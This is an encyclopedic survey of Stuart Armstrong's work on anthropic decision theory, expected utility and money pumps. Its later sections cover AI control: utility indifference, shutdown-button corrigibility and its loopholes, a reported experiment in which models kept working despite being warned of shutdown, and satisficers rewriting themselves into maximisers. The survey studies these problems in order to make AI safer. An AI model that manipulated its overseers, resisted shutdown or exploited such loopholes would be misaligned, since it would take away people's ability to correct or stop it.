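Armstrong derived these results from a few principles. Under the first, consistency, neither of two copies of an agent with the same knowledge and preferences would give up anything of value to change the other's decision. This principle alone determines how a selfless Beauty bets in the original Sleeping Beauty problem. Any money she makes goes to her cause, whether good or bad, and on tails she bets twice. So on Sunday she wants her later selves to follow the total utilitarian's prices, and consistency ensures that they do.

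The agents in the incubator problem have no Sunday on which to precommit, so *Anthropic Decision Theory III* adds the outside agent principle. Under this principle, an additional copy with the same information would not pay to change what the others decide. For readers who found this too strong, Armstrong offered an equivalent version, the total agent principle, under which identical agents decide as if a single agent controlled all their choices.

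Neither principle covers selfish Beauties, whose goals differ because each wants the money for herself. For them Armstrong used the principle of isomorphic decisions, which requires the same choice in any two situations that have the same options, probabilities and utilities for each agent who decides. A selfish Beauty gains 1 − x on heads and loses x on tails. The average utilitarian faces the same payoffs, so the selfish Beauty should also pay up to 1/2.

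The last row of the table comes from Armstrong's "Sleeping Anti-Beauty" variation. On tails, the two copies hate each other, perhaps because they will later have to fight to the death. Each copy's loss is cancelled by her pleasure at her rival's equal loss, so nothing that happens on tails matters to her. She therefore bets as if she were certain of heads, though she need not believe anything unusual about the coin.

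### Whose decisions count

Anthropic decision theory (ADT) generalises this method. An agent first finds every decision linked to its own, then maximises expected utility as if it controlled all of them, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Armstrong counted two decisions as linked only if an agent can prove that they will match, even after the agent acts on that proof. Beauty and a stranger would both pick up a £20 note, but their decisions are not linked, because if Beauty left it on the ground, the stranger would still take it, whereas her copy would not.

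Agents who differ slightly can also have linked decisions. Suppose one of the two Beauties on tails dislikes trading and suffers a £0.05 penalty if she buys. Both are selfless, and the coupon costs £0.60 and pays £1 on tails. If each considers only her own purchase, she expects to lose at least £0.10 and refuses. If they assume that they will act alike, the expected gain is 0.5(−0.60 + 2 × 0.40), or £0.10, which leaves £0.05 for the reluctant Beauty after her penalty. Both buy, so their assumption is correct. At £0.66 the expected gain is only £0.01, so the reluctant Beauty would refuse and the other would buy. The assumption then fails, and they have to decide separately.

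Armstrong's rule was to accept a link between two agents' decisions only if accepting it would make it true and the other agent follows the same rule. He left the more realistic case, where people are likely but not certain to decide alike, for later work.

Responsibility for other people's choices also explains how followers of SIA and SSA can agree on every bet. For the ticket that pays on heads, a follower of SIA who considers only her own purchase breaks even when (1/3)(1 − x) = (2/3)x. A follower of SSA who takes responsibility for every copy's purchase breaks even when (1/2)(1 − x) = (1/2)(2x). Both pay up to 1/3, because SIA doubles the probability of tails relative to heads, and total responsibility doubles the amount lost on tails. Someone who combined SIA with total responsibility would count the extra copy twice and pay only up to 1/5.

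In the paper, Armstrong described copies who vote unanimously and, under SIA, divided responsibility for the result among them. A critic on the forum replied that SIA and SSA then agree only if responsibility is divided by the right number of people. In Psy-Kosh's problem, a follower of SSA who counts all ten participants in the reference class becomes 90% confident of tails on being made a decider. With total responsibility, that person wrongly says "yea". If responsibility is divided among the nine deciders on tails, "yea" is worth 110 and "nay" 140, so the person correctly says "nay". Armstrong cited this mismatch between people in the same position and people who share a decision as a reason to use ADT. ADT does avoid the problem, but the example also shows that SIA and SSA agree less generally than he had suggested.

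### The philosopher and the end of the world

ADT makes the presumptuous philosopher less alarming. In Armstrong's version, the larger universe has a trillion trillion times as many observers. A selfish philosopher who bets on it counts only his own winnings, so he bets at even odds. An altruistic total utilitarian would accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because every philosopher in the larger universe makes the same bet and he values all their winnings. Armstrong suggested that people find the philosopher absurd because they imagine him as selfish, while they tend to imagine Beauty as selfless.

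This explains the bets, but the physicists can't use it to learn which theory is true. A selfish philosopher and an altruistic one could make opposite bets about the same universe without disagreeing about physics.

Armstrong at first discussed the doomsday argument only briefly. Under ADT, only selfish people and average utilitarians act as SSA recommends, and he thought they would have no direct interest in whether humanity survived. He concluded that the doomsday argument did not arise, at least until someone found a better version. The 2017 revision of the paper gives a better version, in which event X would ensure humanity's survival and a large total population, and event Y is equally likely but unrelated to survival. An average utilitarian chooses between £1 if X happens and £1 if Y happens. A pound raises the average less in a larger population, so Y is the better choice. If each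 event has a probability of one half and survival makes the population ten times as large, Y is worth 5.5 times as much as X. The agent gives survival the same probability as everyone else does, even though choosing Y looks like a bet on doom.

### The trouble with selfish agents

Readers focused on the selfish case. Wei Dai asked what a selfish Beauty in the incubator should pay for the heads ticket after learning that she is in Room 1. If she pays up to 1/2 both before and after she learns this, someone can arrange bets on which she is certain to lose money.

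In a reply added to *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), Armstrong accepted that selfish agents have a problem with commitments. Before Beauty knows her room, she can consider a policy of buying the ticket if she turns out to be in Room 1. On tails she has an even chance of being in Room 2 and paying nothing, so the policy is worthwhile at any ticket price below 2/3. Once she knows she is in Room 1, she no longer cares about the other Beauty and will pay only 1/2. If she doesn't keep to her earlier policy, she is open to exploitation.

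Armstrong gave a similar account of Adam and Eve. If they had once been rational babies who did not know which humans they were, they might have committed themselves to betting as if they were nearly certain to have no descendants. Without that stage, they value bets on having descendants at the ordinary odds.

Wei Dai then proposed a case in which nobody is copied or created. Someone takes 100 people off the street, tosses a coin, and tells 99 of them the true result and one the opposite. If you hear "heads", you should presumably pay up to $0.99 for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed heads. Wei Dai argued that Armstrong's method allows a selfish person to pay only $0.50 if they average over just the people they might be, namely those who heard "heads". In a universe so large that everything happens somewhere, such a person could never learn anything from evidence.

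Armstrong instead averaged over all 100 people and got the expected answer of $0.99. When Wei Dai insisted on the narrower group, Armstrong replied that the calculation must also account for "heads" being much more likely to be heard if the coin landed heads. This corrects the answer, but a selfish person now needs to know whom to average over, so the reference class problem, which ADT was supposed to remove, seems to return.

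Another reader, Manfred, found a gap in the principle of isomorphic decisions. Suppose that on tails, a second coin toss splits the two Beauties between separate worlds, so that each lives alone. An average utilitarian would now pay up to 2/3 for the tails coupon instead of 1/2. Each Beauty's winnings and the odds of being her are the same as before, and Manfred argued that the principle did not rule out treating the two situations alike. Armstrong replied that average utilitarians obviously care who shares their world. He then reworded the principle to require the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each.

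Manfred also complained, more broadly, that UDT's answer to Psy-Kosh's problem was already known and that the task was to understand why the usual reasoning fails. Armstrong thought it fails because standard decision theory has no proper way to handle identical agents who follow a common policy.

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2014 with a post called *"Solving" selfishness for UDT*, which he later included in *Anthropic Decision Theory* (Armstrong 2021), his collection of the series. He concluded that selfishness can mean several things once people can be copied. Even selfish people care about their future selves, and ordinary usage does not settle which copies count as themselves. In the 2017 revision, he attributes SSA-like behaviour to average utilitarians and to "psychologically selfish" agents, where in the 2011 paper he had referred simply to selfish agents. He also replaces the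 old principles with anthropic diachronic consistency, irrelevant outside details and irrelevant inside details. *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"* announced the revised paper as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Is there a probability behind the bet?

Some readers were delighted, and one had told a friend that Armstrong had solved anthropics. Another found the theory rather obvious and asked how it differed from Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which also treats identical computations as making one choice. Armstrong took "obvious" as a sign that he had explained himself well, and said he was the first to apply such ideas to anthropic reasoning. In fact, Wei Dai's 2001 proposal came first, and Wei Dai asked him in the comments to cite it.

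The most serious complaint was that Sleeping Beauty was never a decision problem. It asks how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads, and she can have a degree of confidence without being offered a bet. Armstrong answered that people with different probabilities can make the same decision in every anthropic case, so talking about the real odds is an error. A reader objected that we can infer a person's probability from the price they pay if we know how much they value the prize. Armstrong replied that we also need to know whether they think their choice determines what their copies do. The reader was not persuaded, because ordinary choices do not reveal probabilities separately from values either.

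A later critic illustrated the point with a fair coin and three unrelated people. If A correctly guesses heads, A gets $100. If A correctly guesses tails, B and C get $100 each. An altruistic A should guess tails and a selfish A should guess heads, but the probability of heads is the same for both. Armstrong was right that bets in anthropic problems depend on values, but it doesn't follow that there is no probability to disagree about. To reach that conclusion, he also has to assume that a belief means nothing beyond the actions it supports.

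Armstrong later dropped the most sweeping claim of his 2011 work but kept its practical method. In *Anthropic probabilities*, he recalled having claimed that questions about anthropic probability have no answer, and now said that they have several, because people are asking different questions. Decision theory identifies the question that matters for the choice at hand.

Carlsmith prefers SIA but does not base his case for it on bets, because what someone should bet depends on their values and decision theory as well as their probabilities. He grants that SIA can recommend actions a person would have wanted to rule out in advance. But such conflicts are common elsewhere, and counterfactual mugging produces one without anthropic uncertainty.

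### Keeping the probabilities after all

Another approach is to choose anthropic probabilities that lead to good decisions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, recommends taking both boxes, because the prediction has already been made. But if you think there is an even chance that you are a simulation the predictor is running, taking only the closed box might cause the predictor to fill the real one. The expected value of taking one box is then $499,500 higher than that of taking both.

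Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that when all such dependence comes from exact copies, the best advance policy is compatible with causal decision theory and a generalised form of the 1/3 answer to Sleeping Beauty. Armstrong's follower of SIA who considers only her own purchase is a simple example. Cooper and colleagues extended the result to predictors and to people who only resemble the agent. In one of their cases, a woman can treat her twin as if the twin ran three simulations of her and usually did what most of them did.

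The method requires other people's behaviour to change smoothly as the agent's policy changes. If their behaviour can jump, then in some cases no reasonable theory of where the agent is will make causal decision theory agree with the best policy. Even where the method works, it shows only that the best policy is one of those that causal decision theory permits.

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) changes Beauty's goal instead. If she maximises the growth rate of her wealth (the Kelly criterion), the bets she makes before falling asleep agree with those she makes on waking, and nobody can construct a set of bets that guarantees she loses money. This supports Armstrong's view that the problem's description must include Beauty's goal.

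The older question is also still debated. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 as the right degree of belief in heads by imagining an outsider, Prince Probability, who meets Beauty while she is awake. If he visits on one of the two days at random, she is certain to be awake on tails but has a one-half chance of being awake on heads, so finding her awake should lower his probability of heads to 1/3. The paper holds that Beauty learns the same thing from waking. Someone who favours 1/2 can reply that the prince might have found her asleep, whereas she was certain to wake at least once.

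*Decision relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* applies ADT to estimates of how many civilisations spread through space. It treats choosing a plan as a bet over possible universes and gives more weight to universes where the plan would make more difference.

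## Expected utility, money pumps and AI

Anthropic decision theory tells agents to maximise expected utility, whatever they value. Two years before he proposed it, Armstrong asked why anyone should maximise expected utility. The standard answer is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which are any processes that lead to different outcomes with given probabilities. Under this theorem, people whose preferences obey four axioms choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

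- **Completeness:** Given any two lotteries, you prefer one of them or are indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C.
- **Continuity:** If you prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** If you prefer A to B, you also prefer a chance *t* of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance *t* of B, and otherwise C. This holds whatever C is.

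Armstrong thought the first three axioms very solid and independence the most controversial. Suppose you prefer a 50% chance of $1 million to a 10% chance of $10 million, and then learn that you have one chance in ten of playing. Your options are now a 5% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of $10 million. Independence requires you to still prefer the chance at the smaller prize.

Many people violate the axiom in a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer €1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million, even though the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of €1 million removed from each.

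### Many lotteries at once

In *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009), Armstrong replaced independence with two weaker conditions. Both assume a utility function, so every lottery has a mean and a standard deviation (how widely its results spread around the mean).

Under his "standard deviation bound", a lottery with a narrow enough spread is almost as good as getting its mean for certain. Formally, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any positive mean μ, you prefer a lottery with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ to a guaranteed (1 − ε)μ. The other condition is that you are not risk loving, so you never prefer a lottery with a positive mean to getting that mean for certain.

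Suppose you must accept or refuse each of *n* independent lotteries, all with the same mean β > 0 and a standard deviation below K. Armstrong proved that if *n* is large enough, you must accept nearly all of them. Together they have a mean of *n*β but a standard deviation below K√*n*, so the mean grows faster than the spread. Once *n* is greater than (K/δβ)², the spread is narrow enough for you to prefer the whole set to a guaranteed (1 − ε)*n*β. If you refused more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the rest would have a mean below that guaranteed amount. Since you are not risk loving, you would prefer the whole set.

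Lotteries with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 show how slowly this happens:

| Number of lotteries | Total mean | Total standard deviation | Spread as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

Armstrong used the example of valuing lotteries at their mean minus half their standard deviation, a rule that meets both of his conditions. Someone who follows it values a single lottery at −4 and refuses it, but values 10,000 of them together at 9,500 and accepts. Armstrong extended the theorem to lotteries with different means, provided that the means all exceed some fixed positive amount. The theorem does not cover lotteries that tend to win or lose together, such as investments that would all fail in the same crash, because their combined spread may not shrink relative to the mean.

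The post restated the first half of an earlier one, *Extreme risks*, which had confused readers. Armstrong had used A + B to mean holding two lotteries at once, while the independence axiom concerns a chance of getting one or the other. A reader told him that the whole argument rested on confusing the two. Armstrong disagreed, but he said the original should be "staked through the heart" and rewrote the argument.

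### Money pumps and one-off choices

*Money pumping*, from November 2009, gives a more direct reason to obey the axioms: breaking them can cost you money. A money pump is a series of trades that takes you back to where you started. You find every trade acceptable and at least one attractive, so someone can charge you a little for that one. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can move you from C to B to A and back to C, collecting a fee at each step.

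A money pump that exploits a violation of independence also needs a chance event between the trades. Suppose you prefer A to B on their own, but prefer B to A when there is also some chance of getting C instead. You start with a ticket that gives you either A or C. You pay a penny to change the A to a B, and then the draw takes place. If you get C, you have lost a penny, because your original ticket would also have given you C. If you get B, you pay another penny to swap it for A, which your original ticket would have given you, so you have lost two pennies.

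Readers disagreed about whether this applies to a choice made only once. SilasBarta argued that Armstrong's theorem supported an old defence of people who violate independence in the Allais paradox, because they chose between lotteries once, were never offered the later trades, and would move towards expected utility if they expected many more lotteries. tommccabe replied that a money pump never has to pay out any of the lotteries. A trader can sell you one for $5, exchange it for another, buy that back for $4 and start again, so there are no winnings to average out.

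SilasBarta answered that preferring one thing to another doesn't commit you to trading them on demand. For example, after buying a chocolate bar for a dollar, you may not want a second. In reply, tommccabe pointed out that you then have a chocolate bar, whereas after a full round of trades you have exactly what you started with, minus the money. He also cited experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people, including gamblers in Las Vegas, acted as money pumps. One subject kept his inconsistent preferences even after the experimenter explained the problem. The experiments show that some people can be exploited this way, but not that everyone who makes the usual Allais choices would accept the trades that exploit them. As tommccabe conceded, Armstrong's two conditions do not seem to rule out those choices.

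People can also notice what is happening and stop trading. A reader objected that this offers limited protection, since a group of traders could take turns over many years. Armstrong saw the effort to avoid money pumps as a reason for people to behave more like expected utility maximisers.

### Rare and extreme events

Armstrong concluded the series by recommending expected utility for nearly all decisions. Even if you are unlikely to meet a money pump on a particular occasion, it is hard to combine two decision theories and keep checking which one applies. But you can't use the money pumps or the theorem to decide what to do about a rare, enormous gamble that nobody will exploit and that you won't face often enough for the results to average out.

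Armstrong's examples included the risk to humanity from a rogue AI and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger makes an enormous promise or threat that you cannot quite rule out. Another was a version of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a coin is tossed until it lands tails and the prize doubles with each toss. If the prizes are in units of utility, the game has infinite expected utility, even though it usually ends within a few tosses. Armstrong held that you must follow expected utility if you expect to meet Pascal's mugger a vast number of times, but that otherwise following it is only one option. He preferred to penalise "monstrously large standard deviations" when such cases were rare.

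He applied this to the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on AI risk. By his estimate, the expected benefit of its budget grew much faster than the budget, so maximising expected utility would mean spending everything on lottery tickets with huge jackpots. He was glad that the institute did not do this. Readers suggested more ordinary reasons why it didn't, such as that it might not expect increasing returns or might have better ways to raise the money. One pointed out that if all that matters is reaching some fixed sum, maximising expected utility means maximising the chance of reaching it.

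Penalizing spread can also mean rejecting a free chance to win. Suppose you value a gamble at its mean minus half its standard deviation. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so its value is −5. The rule therefore implies that you should refuse the ticket, even though you cannot lose. A penalty that applies only to extremely large spreads would still rule out free tickets with a tiny chance of an extremely large prize. Armstrong's arguments leave room for departures from expected utility, but anyone proposing a replacement still has to explain why someone should turn down such a ticket.

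LessWrong members have since reopened the debate about independence. One critic of the axiom argued that people can violate it without becoming money pumps if they choose a plan at the start and carry it out. In the trade above, they would pay once to change the A to a B and then keep the B. This requires them to act against their current preference once C is no longer possible. People who instead predict their own later choices and plan around them are only partly protected, because they can still pay for something they could have kept for free. Wei Dai recalled that doubts about independence had helped lead him to UDT, though another reader thought that UDT still satisfies the axiom when it chooses between whole policies.

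The same critic objected that Armstrong's theorem assumes that gains add up, whereas investments often compound. Suppose each toss of a fair coin multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. Your average wealth rises by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail together leave you with only 90% of what you had. After 50 of each, you have about 0.5% of your original wealth. This is a good reason not to maximise expected money, but a weak reason to give up the independence axiom because, as a reader replied, someone who maximises the expected logarithm of their final wealth would refuse the bet and still obey the axiom.

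### Making an AI indifferent

Armstrong's posts on AI were more practical. In *Advice for AI makers* (January 2010), he asked readers what to tell a friend who was about to start programming AI and wanted to make it safer. *The AI in a box boxes you* (2010) is a puzzle about an AI that threatens copies of its keeper, who cannot rule out being one of them.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, guarded by a person ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity. A capable AI would anticipate this and try to seize the detonator or manipulate the guard. Armstrong proposed changing the AI's utility function so that it would not care whether the explosives went off.

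The forum version, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, gives a numerical example. The guard's button triggers a quantum measurement that detonates the explosives if the result is 1, which is almost certain. An AI that tries to take over has a 1% chance of failing for reasons other than the explosives if it ignores the guard, and a 2% chance if it also tries to control the guard. If it values being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it does better to ignore the guard, who can then destroy it.

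The method does not require anyone to know what the AI values. Armstrong grouped together all possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within a group E, the worlds where X = 1 form E₁ and those where X = 0 form E₀. With *u* for the AI's original utility function and U for the average utility of a set of worlds, weighted by their probabilities, the new utility of a world ω is:

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X = 1

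v(ω) = u(ω) otherwise

The average over E₁ is now U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), or just U(E₀). Both results of the measurement have the same expected utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing their probabilities.

Armstrong's first version used one correction for all the worlds at once, and Bostrom found a flaw in it. Suppose there are two equally likely histories before X:

| | Utility if X = 0 | Original utility if X = 1 | With one overall correction | With a correction for each history |
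|---|---|---|---|---|
| First history | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second history | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The single correction makes both columns of results average 1, so the AI starts out indifferent. But once it learns it is in the first history, it prefers X = 0, which is worth 2 instead of 1. Correcting each history separately prevents this.

Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement so that the AI could not discover in advance that X = 0 was impossible. That discovery would make the formula divide zero by zero. He expected a self-improving AI to keep the correction in most cases, but admitted he was not certain. The AI might also put a higher value on defecting in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

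One reader noticed that the AI would act as if it were certain that X would be 0. Changing its beliefs could produce the same behaviour, though Armstrong thought it unwise to make a powerful AI believe something false. The reader also doubted that the explosives would help much. The AI would still have to reckon with other countermeasures, such as someone cutting the power, and might appear cooperative until it could defeat them all. Armstrong granted that the explosives might make only a small difference. He suggested other uses for the method, such as making a question-answering AI indifferent to the effects of its answers by giving each answer a tiny chance of being erased before anyone reads it.

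Another reader described a way to exploit indifference. If you are indifferent to dying, you could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for someone to kill you if it loses. You survive only if you win, so the correction seems to make death as good as winning. Armstrong replied that his formula only compares worlds with the same history up to X. By the time of the measurement the ticket has already lost, so the correction gives you the value of surviving with a losing ticket. The reader accepted this.

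A similar problem returned in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-wrote and which applied a variation of the technique to a shutdown button. If the programmers press the button, the AI receives a correction that makes shutdown worth as much, on average, as it would have expected without the press. The AI then shuts down when asked and will not give up anything to change the probability of being asked.

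But suppose the AI gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, when the AI gets 10, and the correction would make shutdown worth 10 as well, so the AI builds the arm. Armstrong's earlier answer does not help here, because the coin lands before the press and determines whether it happens, whereas earlier bad luck does not affect a quantum measurement.

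The AI in this model also has no reason to give the systems it builds its own shutdown behaviour. If it wrote software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that the machines stopped when someone pressed the button. Soares and colleagues noted that a newer version by Armstrong avoided this fault, but made agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

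Later work found similar weaknesses. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined a naive version of utility indifference, in which an AI that is shut down receives a reward equal to what it would have expected from that point on. The AI may still avoid situations in which someone could press the shutdown button, because this reward does not make up for what it loses by entering them. *Human Control* (2023) proved that utility indifference can work under certain assumptions, including that the human stays vigilant and that the AI can still obey no matter what it has done before. If these assumptions fail, the AI may not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build other agents that ignore it.

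*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists several other approaches that researchers have tried. In one, the AI accepts shutdown because it is trying to serve a human whose wishes it does not fully know. This assumes that someone has already given the AI the right general aim. In another, the AI has preferences only between futures of the same length, so it gains nothing by prolonging its own operation.

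Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that indifference to length can make an AI much less useful. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length plays the short game half the time, however many coins the long game offers.

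Thorstad also doubts that we have good evidence that AI would resist shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe. He discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models that asking for another maths problem would shut them down. The three most capable kept going in 88% to 95% of cases. Telling them to allow shutdown cut this to 2% or less in GPT-5 and o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4, which dropped to 2% with a stronger instruction. Thorstad adds that an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an AI that cares about people would have reason to comply. His argument is reassuring only if the AI does care, and Armstrong designed utility indifference for an AI whose motives we do not know.

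### Satisficers

A less ambitious AI might seem safer. A satisficer stops trying once its expected utility reaches a target, whereas a maximiser always wants more. With a target of nine paperclips, for instance, a satisficer is content when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which *Satisficer*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, dates to 21 October 2011, Armstrong argued that such an AI could be as dangerous as a maximiser. With U for utility and E for its expected value, his argument rests on an inequality:

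E(U, if some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U, if some agent satisfices U)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes does not. So if a satisficer has a plan for reaching its target, a maximiser could carry out the plan at least as well. For an AI that can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may also be simpler than working out the plan. Armstrong allowed one exception, when other agents would punish the AI for being a maximiser.

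The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable way to reach the target, but not that a satisficer would prefer it. A reader called BruceyB gave an example where it is the only way. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total would be 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, making her expected total exactly nine. She therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser before the toss. An agent using UDT would not need to rewrite itself, since it could choose the policy of waiting from the start.

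Some readers thought the problem came from Armstrong's definition. His satisficer would be happy with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. If paperclips beyond the ninth had no value, it would reject that gamble and just make nine. Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximiser whose utility function has an upper limit. He had warned in the post that such an agent might count its paperclips obsessively to become ever more certain that it had enough.

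When a reader asked what a satisficer does if several actions would meet its target, Armstrong said it would need some way to break ties. It could not just aim to stay above the target from then on, because it might blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its expectations. He returned to the question in March 2015 in *Satisficers' undefined behaviour*, and followed it that month with two attempts to design a satisficer that would stay limited.
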